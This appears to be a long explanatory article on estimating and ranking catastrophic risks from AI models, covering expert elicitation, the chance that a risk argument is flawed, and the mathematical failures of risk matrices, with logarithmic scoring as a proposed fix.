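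Only seven people finished the workshop, and the researchers excluded answers from two participants who had misread the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

The larger SaferAI study covered nine types of cyberattack. For each, the team estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and records the results. In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI. None of the four factors drove the increase across all the scenarios.

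Murray and colleagues approached 43 human experts. Nine estimated AI's effects, and only for one scenario. Each had to supply 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, the team used an AI model to play five invented cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. They differed much more on quantities such as damage or the number of attackers, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

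SaferAI's methodology paper also says that its method handles extreme outcomes poorly, which matters most for a risk like D. The experts estimated ranges around an average, and people find it hard to judge rare, very large losses intuitively. The method therefore probably underestimates total risk when a few huge losses account for most of it, so the paper recommends modeling such tail risks separately.

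Experts have even less evidence about biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity has decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, while no comparable record exists for biological attacks. Because experts have to reason about attacks that have not occurred, the paper recommends that panels include specialists in biological weapons and biodefense, as well as biologists who can interpret test results.

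One such exercise estimated a risk close to risk D. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the survey asked about the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

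The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 24 times the invented likelihood of risk D, for a similar number of deaths. However, this increase covers every model in the world, so a single developer would have to estimate its own share. A median also doesn't show the spread of opinion, and a few experts with much higher estimates could raise the mean well above it.

Superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, often disagree with specialists about the likelihood of harms that have never happened. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a tournament with 170 participants, about half from each group. The two groups disagreed substantially about the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, even though the author considered their forecasts probably the best available.

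### Whether anyone has tested the estimates

No AI-enabled catastrophe has happened, so no one has been able to check estimates of one against records, as an insurer can with a flood model. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for such records would defeat the purpose of the models.

Researchers can instead test a single step on the path to a harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of a randomized trial's result with the actual result. The trial, run by the research group Active Site, measured how access to AI models affects people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the result, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of how likely a large human-caused outbreak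 is in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together.

The trial is evidence of how well the forecasters judge laboratory skills, but not of how well they can estimate how many groups will try to cause a pandemic. The forecasters treated laboratory skill as only part of the risk. If a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of an outbreak only to double.

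SaferAI also tested its review process by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities in a cyber risk model before sending it to an expert, who objected to all three. This is weak evidence because it comes from one reviewer, and it shows only that the reviewer could spot values that seemed wrong to a specialist. A stronger test will be possible as losses accumulate. If a model predicts ten times as much cyber damage and yearly losses don't change, its developers should revise it.

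The estimates can help set priorities even if they are inaccurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions. Two models might produce very different estimates of annual damage but identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. That would give a team some reason to start with that safeguard, unless the models share a mistake.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

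A very low estimate needs particular scrutiny. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered arguments that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the argument that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that the argument itself may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

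P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety team calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The case where the reasoning is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more precise calculation based on the same reasoning would barely change the total.

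The correction can change risk D's ranking. The less pessimistic estimate of its likelihood is 0.001%. If there is a 10% chance that the scenario leaves out something important, and the likelihood in that case is 0.1%, the overall likelihood is about 0.011%. The expected loss then rises from $10 million to about $109 million, just above risk C's. The same correction raises the central estimate only from 0.05% to 0.055%, so it matters most for low estimates that would push a catastrophe down the list.

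Nobody knows P(X|not A) either, so a team could make any risk look large by choosing a high value. A mistake could also have made the original estimate too high. The best available value for P(X|not A) is the probability the team would have given X without the argument, and the team should record its reasons for that value. It can also look for a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two arguments each supported one in a million and each had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. The total probability of X would then fall from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million.

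### When no number is credible

When a team can't defend a single figure, it can give a range and note which inputs produced each end. For risk D, the range would run from 0.001% to 0.5%. A range is more informative than a word such as "remote", which people interpret very differently.

The team can also work backward from the ranking and ask how likely D must be to rank above C. D's impact is $1 trillion and C's expected loss is $100 million, so D has the higher expected loss if its likelihood is above 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Experts who can't agree on D's likelihood may still agree that it is above that threshold, which is an easier question. The comparison still depends on the accuracy of the figures for C and for D's impact.

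A plausibility test requires no probability estimate. The team keeps a scenario under review if it can trace a complete path from the model to the harm and can't rule out any step. California's SB 53 comes close to this, since its "foreseeable and material" standard sets no minimum probability. The test keeps teams from dismissing rare harms for lack of data. But a great many imaginable disasters would pass, so teams can use it to choose which risks to list but not to rank them.

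Another substitute is to rate vulnerability, meaning how easily the harm could occur if someone tried to cause it. For risk D, the company would consider whether the model can give decisive help, whether testers can get past its safeguards, whether staff would notice the misuse, and what barriers remain outside the company. The company can check most of this directly, but it cannot count secret groups. The rating will overstate the likelihood of harms that no one wants to cause, and it can miss accidents, which need no attacker.

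Frontier developers already do something similar when they set capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model passes certain tests. In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds don't measure risk, so developers can't tell how much their safeguards reduce risk or whether those safeguards are sufficient.

NIST's AI RMF covers unmeasured risks in three places. Section 1.2.1 (1.1.1 in the online edition) explains that measurement can fail because there is no consensus on reliable methods, metrics can be too simple or open to gaming, and a risk that is latent today may grow as a system changes. An organization using the framework lists its unmeasured risks under MEASURE 1.1 and, under MEASURE 3.2, considers ways to track risks that current techniques can't readily assess or that have no metrics yet.

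These provisions keep an unmeasured risk on file but don't rank it. If the company's software treats a blank likelihood as zero, or a cautious employee enters the lowest level, risk D will drop to the bottom without anyone having judged it unlikely. The company should instead mark the likelihood as "not established" and enter the range, the weakest assumption behind it and the date of the next review. It will still need a rule for how much to spend on a risk marked this way. For D, the review should come early if a new model does better in an uplift study, because decisive help is the input that contributes most to the range.

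## How matrices and scores can rank catastrophic risks last

The five-by-five matrix from the first section puts the four invented risks in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses.

| Invented risk | Likelihood level | Impact level | Score | Priority | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faulty advice | 5 | 4 | 20 | high | $1.9 million |
| B, leaked conversations | 3 | 5 | 15 | high | $10 million |
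| C, infrastructure attack | 2 | 5 | 10 | medium | $100 million |
| D, pandemic pathogen | 1 | 5 | 5 | medium | $500 million |

Risk D has about 260 times the expected loss of risk A but a quarter of its score. Adding the ranks instead of multiplying them gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the order stays the same. A manager using either score, with money to treat two risks, would choose A and B, which make up about 2% of the total expected loss.

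The company in this example followed common practice. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, a paper on matrices in workplace safety, cites two standards committees whose examples do the same. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest focusing on the AI risks with the highest products. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review for developers that aim to build artificial general intelligence, suggests using matrices to compare catastrophic AI risks with other types of risk, which is the comparison that goes wrong in this example.

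### Where the reversal comes from

The ceiling effect is part of the cause. B, C and D are all at impact level 5, so only likelihood separates them, and D is the least likely. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* proposes giving impact more weight for catastrophic risks, but this doesn't solve the problem. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that weights impact at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4. (Wall writes the formula as a product, in which the weights could not affect the ranking, but the cell scores are weighted sums.) With those weights, A scores 4.4, B 4.2, C 3.8 and D 3.4. If impact had 99% of the weight, D would pass A but still rank behind B and C.

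Removing the cap also leaves the pandemic (D) in last place. On the eight-level impact scale from the second section, risks A to D are at levels 2, 3, 5 and 8. Multiplying these by the same likelihood levels gives scores of 10, 9, 10 and 8.

The remaining fault is that the score is calculated by multiplying ranks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) relies on Stevens's classification of scales, under which multiplication is undefined for ordinal ranks. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as dollars or probabilities, on which twice the number means twice the quantity. From A to D, the loss grows by a factor of 500,000, but the impact rank grows only by a factor of 4, from 2 to 8. The likelihood falls by a factor of 1,900 and its rank by a factor of 5, so the score goes down.

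Suppose the team instead numbers the impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which keeps them in the same order and is one of the options Krisper lists. The scores become 10 for A, 12 for B, 32 for C and 128 for D. The pandemic now ranks first, although the team has learned nothing new about any of the risks.

Coarse categories also cause range compression, which means that very different values get the same level. Every likelihood under 1% is at level 1, so if new evidence raised D's likelihood from 0.05% to 0.9%, its expected loss would rise from $500 million to $9 billion, but its score would still be 5. A post from the information company Wolters Kluwer describes the same problem in an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which puts an accident with one or two deaths in the same category as the loss of a whole aircraft. Compressing likelihood helps D against A,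 because it shrinks a 1,900-fold gap to a factor of 5, but D still ranks below A because the same scale shrinks the gap in impact far more.

Scores can also rank a rarer, more severe risk too high. Krisper retells an example in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the ten-pound spill would get higher priority because its severity rating is higher. But the smaller leak spills more fuel overall, 52.5 pounds a week. A company therefore can't correct its matrix just by moving every rare, severe risk up a level.

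### Cox's three conditions

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how far any matrix can agree with the quantities behind it. A blog post for project managers, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, sets out the argument. Likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, where an impact of 1 is the worst loss on the scale. Equal steps divide each axis, so each category in a five-by-five matrix covers 0.2. Risk is likelihood times impact. Red is the highest priority and green the lowest, and Cox asks a matrix to meet three conditions:

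- Weak consistency: every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- Betweenness: any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red cell passes through a cell of another color on the way. A small rise in likelihood and impact then can't turn green straight into red.
- Consistent coloring: a cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. The mirror image of this rule defines green. A cell has an intermediate color only if it lies between red and green cells, or if its risks overlap with both.

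Weak consistency alone means that a red cell and a green cell can't share an edge. Suppose they meet at a likelihood of 0.2 in the highest-impact column, with red above and green below. A green point just below the edge with an impact of 0.99 has a risk of about 0.198, which is higher than the risk of about 0.162 for a red point just above the edge with an impact of 0.81. The same thing happens at every edge, because edges are horizontal or vertical, while curves of equal risk slope downward and cross them.

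Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the lowest-likelihood row. That row includes likelihoods down to zero, so even at the maximum impact of 1, a likelihood of 0.001 gives a risk of only 0.001. The green cell in the bottom left corner contains the point where likelihood and impact are both 0.1, with a risk of 0.01. A red cell anywhere in the bottom row would therefore contain risks smaller than some in a green cell. The same argument, with the axes swapped, rules out red cells in the lowest-impact column. Both results follow from weak consistency alone, so they hold even if Cox's other two conditions are rejected.

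Under all three conditions, the bottom row must be green. In the illustrative grid from the first section, the smallest risk in any high-priority cell is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. No point in the bottom row has a risk above 0.2, and each of its cells contains risks as small as those in the green corner, so consistent coloring makes the whole row green. The grid rated D's cell as medium, which was already too high on these axes. By Cox's theorem, the bottom row and left column are green in every matrix that meets the three conditions. The second row and second column can't contain red, since each of their cells shares an edge with a green one. For a three-color, three-by-three matrix, the only possible pattern has one red cell in the top right corner, five green cells along the left and bottom, and three yellow cells between them.

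### What the theorem means for a rare catastrophe

On Cox's axes, green is a reasonable color for that corner. Impact has a maximum, so a risk with a small enough likelihood is small compared with anything red. But the axes suit AI risks poorly. If an impact of 1 stands for $1 trillion, the lowest impact category runs up to $200 billion and includes A, B and C. Risk D is in the lowest-likelihood row. All four are green, so a matrix that meets every condition doesn't rank them against each other.

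The company's own scale has no upper limit on impact, so the cell for likelihood 1 and impact 5 contains expected losses from almost nothing to more than any figure on the list. The cell has to be an intermediate color, because its tiny risks rule out red and D's $500 million rules out green when A's $1.9 million is in a red cell. A manager who sees that color can't tell whether the entry is trivial or the company's worst risk. The process-safety consultancy Primatech says that when a matrix's levels differ by orders of magnitude, the cell with the highest severity and lowest likelihood covers the largest part of the risk space, so the events of most interest have the most uncertain risks.

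The ban on red depends on the lowest likelihood category reaching down to zero. If that category instead ran from 0.01% to 1%, and the top impact category started at $100 billion, the smallest expected loss in the cell where they meet would be $10 million. That cell could be red as long as no green cell contained a larger expected loss. The likelihood levels in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) have lower limits above zero. Risk D would belong to the level between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

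In the comments under its post, the blog Eight to Late argues that Cox's results still apply on logarithmic axes, because risk is still likelihood multiplied by impact. That is true if someone only redraws the same categories on a logarithmic scale, but the ban on red no longer follows if the lowest new category starts above zero. The blog does accept another limit, raised by a reader with experience of spaceflight programs. Cox assumes that risk varies continuously, so the results need not hold where the only outcomes are that everything works or everyone dies.

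Cox proved that a category with no lower limit, such as "under 1%", can't be part of a reliable top priority, but not that a matrix has to give rare catastrophes a low priority.

### How often the comparison of two risks is right

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. This is because weak consistency guarantees the correct order only when one risk is red and the other is green. A matrix does not rank two risks of the same color, and it can rank two risks wrongly when one has an intermediate color.

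If hazards are spread evenly over the square, the chance that a random pair has one red and one green member is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%, in the three-by-three pattern above. In the illustrative five-by-five grid, which has six high and eight low cells out of 25, it is about 15%. No company's risks are spread that way, and a company whose risks were all either clearly trivial or clearly severe would have a much higher share of red-green pairs. The four invented risks have no such pairs because none has a low priority, so the matrix isn't guaranteed to rank any pair correctly. It misranks all four of the pairs whose colors differ, whereas tossing a coin would get two of them right on average.

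Cox's best-known claim, that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, also depends on where the risks lie. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes the example. A two-by-two matrix divides frequency and severity into low and high. A hazard's risk is high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. All hazards lie on the line frequency = z − severity, where z is a fixed number.

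Suppose each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, its risk is their product, and the matrix separates low from high at 0.5 on both axes. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so the matrix rates it medium, although its risk is only 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, although its risk is 0.14. Among these hazards, every medium one has a risk below 0.125 and every low one has a risk above it. Whenever the matrix ranks one of them above another, the ranking is therefore wrong, while ranking them at random would be right half the time.

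When z = 1.25, the correlation is just as strongly negative, but the hazards lie further up and to the right. Every hazard rated high on this line has a risk above 0.375 and every hazard rated medium has a risk below it, so the matrix is always right. Negative correlation can therefore ruin a matrix, but it doesn't always. Horizontal and vertical boundaries can't follow curves of equal risk, so errors are possible however the cells are colored. How often they occur depends on the distribution of the risks.

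Vatanpour and colleagues tested the claim on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian prevalence figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81. Risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirms range compression. But every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low. The team produced a misranking only by adding four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was real but had limited practical scope, and they did not advise abandoning matrices. The test was fairly easy, because the categories were logarithmic, the severity figures were the team's own judgments, and no infection rated higher than medium.

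### Whether AI risks are negatively correlated

Likelihood and impact are negatively correlated in the four invented risks only because the figures were chosen that way, but there are better reasons to expect the same pattern in a real developer's list. Vatanpour and colleagues argue that negative correlation is common because risk management has already made the most serious hazards rare. AI developers likewise aim some of their strongest safeguards at weapons risks. The way people compile lists has a similar effect. People don't bother to record harms that are both unlikely and trivial, and a product likely to cause a catastrophe should never be released. That leaves mostly frequent small harms and rare large ones on the list, even if likelihood and impact are unrelated among AI harms in general.

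However, a more capable and more widely used model could make misuse both more frequent and more damaging, so both ratings would rise together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, also found less of a divide between mild and catastrophic risks than the invented list has. Assuming that organizations and governments would add no new measures specific to AI, the experts gave substantial probability both to catastrophic outcomes and to outcomes in the middle of a five-level severity scale. The survey doesn't settle the question, because this finding concerns the spread of outcomes within each risk, while Cox's result concerns the pattern across different risks.

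It is safer to assume that likelihood and impact are negatively correlated in a list that ranges from refunds to pandemics, but the correlation could be positive or negative if the list contains only catastrophic risks. A company can check its own list by plotting its estimated ranges for likelihood and impact before it colors any cells. If the risks lie along a curve of roughly equal expected loss, small differences in where the boundaries fall will decide the ranking.

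### What a correct product leaves out

A company with perfect figures could drop the matrix and rank risks by expected loss. It would still lose information. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

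R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They object to the phrase "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". Multiplying the two makes a rare, very damaging scenario equal to a frequent, mild one. Risk D has the same product as a $500 million bill that arrives every year, but a company could budget for the bill.

To keep the difference visible, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios by damage and plot a risk curve, which shows the probability of a loss at least as large as each amount. If the four invented risks occur independently, the curve has these points:

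| Single loss of at least | Chance within a year |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 96% |
| $50 million | 22% |
| $5 billion | 2.05% |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% |

The four expected losses add up to about $612 million, but no year's losses would be close to that. In about 98 years out of 100 they would total $52 million or less, and in the others at least $5 billion. A manager could not work this out from the $612 million alone. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk. They thought a single curve was also not enough when the frequencies are uncertain, and proposed a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. For risk D, such a family would show the range from 0.001% to 0.5% that the company's three sets of inputs produced.

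Wall thinks the triplet also omits how the decision-maker feels about each outcome. He adds a function that converts a loss into its value to that person. He takes its form from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which the felt size of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. Wall reports exponents between about 0.5 and 0.8, whereas an exponent of 1 would make the felt loss proportional to the actual loss.

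Even without a matrix, the choice of exponent can reverse the ranking of the four risks. At 0.8, D is still the largest. At 0.5, which means taking the square root of each loss before multiplying by its likelihood, D falls to last place, with about a third of C's value. But the exponents describe how people react to their own gains and losses. They don't justify counting the thousandth death in a pandemic for less than the first, particularly when the person deciding is not at risk. Ranking by expected loss is also a choice, since it treats a loss 1,000 times as large as exactly 1,000 times as bad, and a company that does so should be able to defend it.

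### Splitting one catastrophe into ten entries

A ranking also depends on how finely the team divides its scenarios. Suppose biosecurity staff split risk D into ten entries, one for each of ten pathogens. Each has a likelihood of 0.005% and an impact of $1 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $50 million. Risk D ranked first as a single entry with $500 million, but the ten pandemic entries now rank second to eleventh, behind risk C with $100 million. If the company funds only the top entry, it will spend nothing on pandemics, although the danger has not changed.

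On the five-by-five matrix, the ten entries would still score 5 each, because D was already at the lowest likelihood level. Splitting the other risks would lower their scores. Ten kinds of infrastructure attack at 0.2% each would score 5 instead of C's 10. Ten kinds of leak at 2% each would score 10 instead of B's 15, which would move them from high to medium.

Splitting a risk into pathways lowers its rank, because each pathway is less likely than the whole risk. Careful analysis identifies more pathways, so if a team ranks each one separately, the risks it has studied most closely will fall below those it didn't split. A manager who wants fewer high-priority risks could also split them on purpose.

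A list of risks has no naturally correct number of entries. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a scenario is a category. "Pipe break", for instance, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Splitting a category into parts that don't overlap leaves their risk curve unchanged, because the curve adds the probabilities back together. Ten parts at 0.005% each still total 0.05%. Matrix ratings can't be added this way. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists this as a limitation, since no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

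The team therefore has to add up the likelihoods before it assigns any rating. It can group all the entries that end in the same harm, rank the group by its combined likelihood, and keep the ten pathways listed under the group for choosing safeguards. It should decide on the groups before anyone sees the scores. Kaplan and Garrick would add one more entry, labeled "other", for scenarios that no one has thought of. They would estimate its likelihood using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. The evidence would be the years in which no such event has occurred. For risk D, that entry would cover an eleventh pathogen that the staff had not considered.

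## How people use risk matrices, and what redesign repairs

The ranking errors described so far would occur even if everyone read a matrix correctly. In experiments, most people misread the scales, but better labels helped considerably.

### How well readers compare risks

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments with 1,426 and 1,273 people, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex. Each participant saw invented flood risks in either a matrix or a short paragraph. The likelihood levels came from the National Risk Register, the UK government's list of major threats to the country, and each level is about five times as likely as the one below.

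Participants answered 18 comparison questions, such as which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more. Going from the 5–25% level to the 1–5% level lowers the likelihood far more than going from 1–5% to 0.2–1%, but someone who assumes the levels are evenly spaced will think every one-level reduction is the same size.

In the first experiment, people using a standard matrix got 7.6 of the 18 questions right on average, and people reading the text got 7.2, a difference small enough to be chance. People using a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the high-risk corner averaged 7.75. Their improvement over the text group was unlikely to be chance, but it was only about half a question.

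The second experiment also varied the labels on the levels. Some participants saw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before.

| Format and position of the explanation | Correct out of 18, labels 1–5 | Correct out of 18, labels 1–625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate legend | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, explained on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
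| Growing cells, separate legend | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Growing cells, explained on the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate legend | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, explained within the sentences | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Across all formats, the new labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The gain remained without the questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer directly from the labels. The text with a legend did about as well as the best matrices, so most of the gain came from the numbers rather than the grid.

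Cambridge's Winton Centre, where the researchers worked, turned the results into advice for designers. In the Centre's poster, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report 7 correct answers out of 18 for the usual matrix and 11 for a redesign with growing cells and the new labels. They add that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix of this shape. But the evidence for the shape is weaker than the evidence for the labels, since a standard matrix with the new labels also scored almost 11.

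The poster also warns that in further studies, under review when it appeared, people preferred actions that moved a risk from one color to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. This preference could distort an AI developer's budget. Suppose one safeguard would cut the likelihood of risk B, the leaked conversations, from 20% to 9%, and another would cut that of risk D, the pandemic, from 0.05% to 0.01%. On the five-by-five grid, the first safeguard moves B from high to medium and lowers its expected loss by $5.5 million. The second lowers D's expected loss by $400 million but leaves D in the same cell.

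These results come from members of the public, and only 359 of the 1,260 participants in the second experiment were already familiar with risk matrices. Those 359 performed comparatively well with the standard format, so professional risk managers might gain less from a redesign. The labels covered only a 625-fold range, while the losses from A and D differ by a factor of 500,000.

### What people understand by "unlikely"

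Many matrices label their rows with words instead of numbers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community interpreted such words in 13 sentences based on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "unlikely" as under 33% and "very unlikely" as under 10%. One group saw no definitions, a second could open a table of them at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word.

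People who saw no numbers in the sentences gave a median estimate of 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Even among those who could consult the table, only 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell entirely below 10%. Printing a range next to the words lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, which is still too high. A few sentences contained confusing double negatives, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

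Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pull toward 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, and adding numbers beside the words again helped. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public's average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%. Professionals can disagree as widely. Sutherland and colleagues cite intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

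Redefining the probability words also helps. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes cutoffs based on how people ordinarily use these words. About 40% of readers' estimates agreed with these cutoffs, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Budescu still recommends always giving a numerical range with the word.

A manager who reads "very unlikely" as 33% would overestimate risk D's likelihood by a factor of 660. This mistake would move D up the list and the usual matrix moves it down, but the company can't assume the two errors will cancel out.

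### Thirty papers from the petroleum industry

Oil companies use risk matrices to rank accidents ranging from minor fluid losses to blowouts. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed how the industry's technical papers apply them. A database search returned 527 papers. The reviewers removed 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices and demonstrated one, and then dropped repeated examples, which left 30.

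All 30 broke at least one of Cox's consistency rules. In eight, a rare and very costly accident could get a lower-priority color than accidents with smaller expected losses. In the reviewers' example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million falls in a yellow cell, even though its expected loss of $12.5 million is greater than the largest they show in a red cell, $11.25 million. Risk D has the same problem on the company's matrix.

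The definitions also varied. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. In the six papers with enough data to check, 83% of likelihood ratings and 52% of impact ratings were between the ends of the scale. Thomas and colleagues see this as evidence that people avoid extreme ratings. It is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many of those risks belonged in the middle. An even spread across a five-level scale would put 60% of ratings in the middle three levels.

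The reviewers then used a published drilling example with three possible accidents to test whether arbitrary choices change a ranking. In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher number means a worse risk. The other five reverse the scale, so 1 is the worst level and the risk with the lowest product gets top priority.

| Drilling accident | Probability | Loss | Score if high is worse | Score if low is worse |
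|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

The blowout moves from last to first although nothing about the well has changed. Risk D does too. It came last when the company combined its five likelihood levels with the eight-level impact scale. With both scales reversed, risks A to D score 7, 18, 16 and 5, and D comes first because the lowest score now has priority.

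The ranking also depends on the widths of the categories. If the lowest probability category in the drilling example ends at 1% and each later boundary is double the one before, the three accidents score 24, 25 and 24, and the well-control problem ranks first. If each boundary is instead 2.5 times the one before, they score 24, 20 and 18, and the fluid losses rank first. Thomas and colleagues found this instability in three of the four arrangements they tried.

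The review shows that specialists had presented faulty matrix designs as best practice. The 30 papers can't show how the average oil company uses matrices, because the reviewers selected papers that promoted them. The review also examined only published examples, not the decisions that followed.

### Adding ranks on a logarithmic scale

The main repair is to make each level a fixed multiple of the one below and to add the ranks instead of multiplying them. It works because of a property of logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying two numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms:

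log(likelihood × impact) = log(likelihood) + log(impact)

| Invented risk | Log of likelihood | Log of impact in dollars | Sum | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faulty advice | −0.02 | 6.30 | 6.3 | $1.9 million |
| B, leaked conversations | −0.70 | 7.70 | 7.0 | $10 million |
| C, infrastructure attack | −1.70 | 9.70 | 8.0 | $100 million |
| D, pandemic pathogen | −3.30 | 12.00 | 8.7 | $500 million |

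The sums rank the four risks by expected loss. Each extra point means ten times the expected loss, so the 0.7-point difference between C and D represents a factor of five. Reversing the numbering of both scales can't change this ranking, because the smallest sum would then mark the largest expected loss.

A team that prefers whole categories can use the eight-level impact scale and give likelihood the same tenfold steps. Level 5 runs from 10% to 100%, level 4 from 1% to 10%, and so on down to level 1, from 0.001% to 0.01%. Adding the two levels gives 7 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. Multiplying them gives 10, 15, 20 and 16, which puts C ahead of D again.

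*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that logarithmic axes better separate hazards whose risks span a wide range. Krisper describes a version of this method that carmakers already use. Engineers following the car-safety standard ISO 26262 rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it. All three scales are logarithmic, and the engineers add the ranks to find which safety requirements apply. Krisper warns that borderline ratings matter because dropping one class can halve the development effort. An AI developer whose release date depended on such a total would have a similar reason to choose the lower rank.

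### What a logarithmic scale can't fix

Whole categories are still coarse. Each spans a tenfold range of likelihood or impact, so the expected losses of two risks with the same total can differ by up to a factor of 100. A total of 10 covers expected losses from $100 million to $10 billion, and a total of 9 covers $10 million to $1 billion. Because these ranges overlap, a risk that scores 9 can be worse than one that scores 10. Only a gap of at least two points guarantees the order, so the totals reliably show that D outranks A and B, but not that it outranks C.

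Narrower categories would reduce the overlap. If each level were about 3.2 times the one below, risks with the same total would differ by at most a factor of ten. But the company's three sets of inputs for D's likelihood ran from 0.001% to 0.5%, a factor of 500. That puts D's logarithmic score between 7.0 and 9.7, while C is at 8.0, so the team should draw D as a bar rather than a dot. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016) notes that how to show such uncertainty has received relatively little scientific attention.

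If the team has no likelihood for a risk at all, no scale can supply one.

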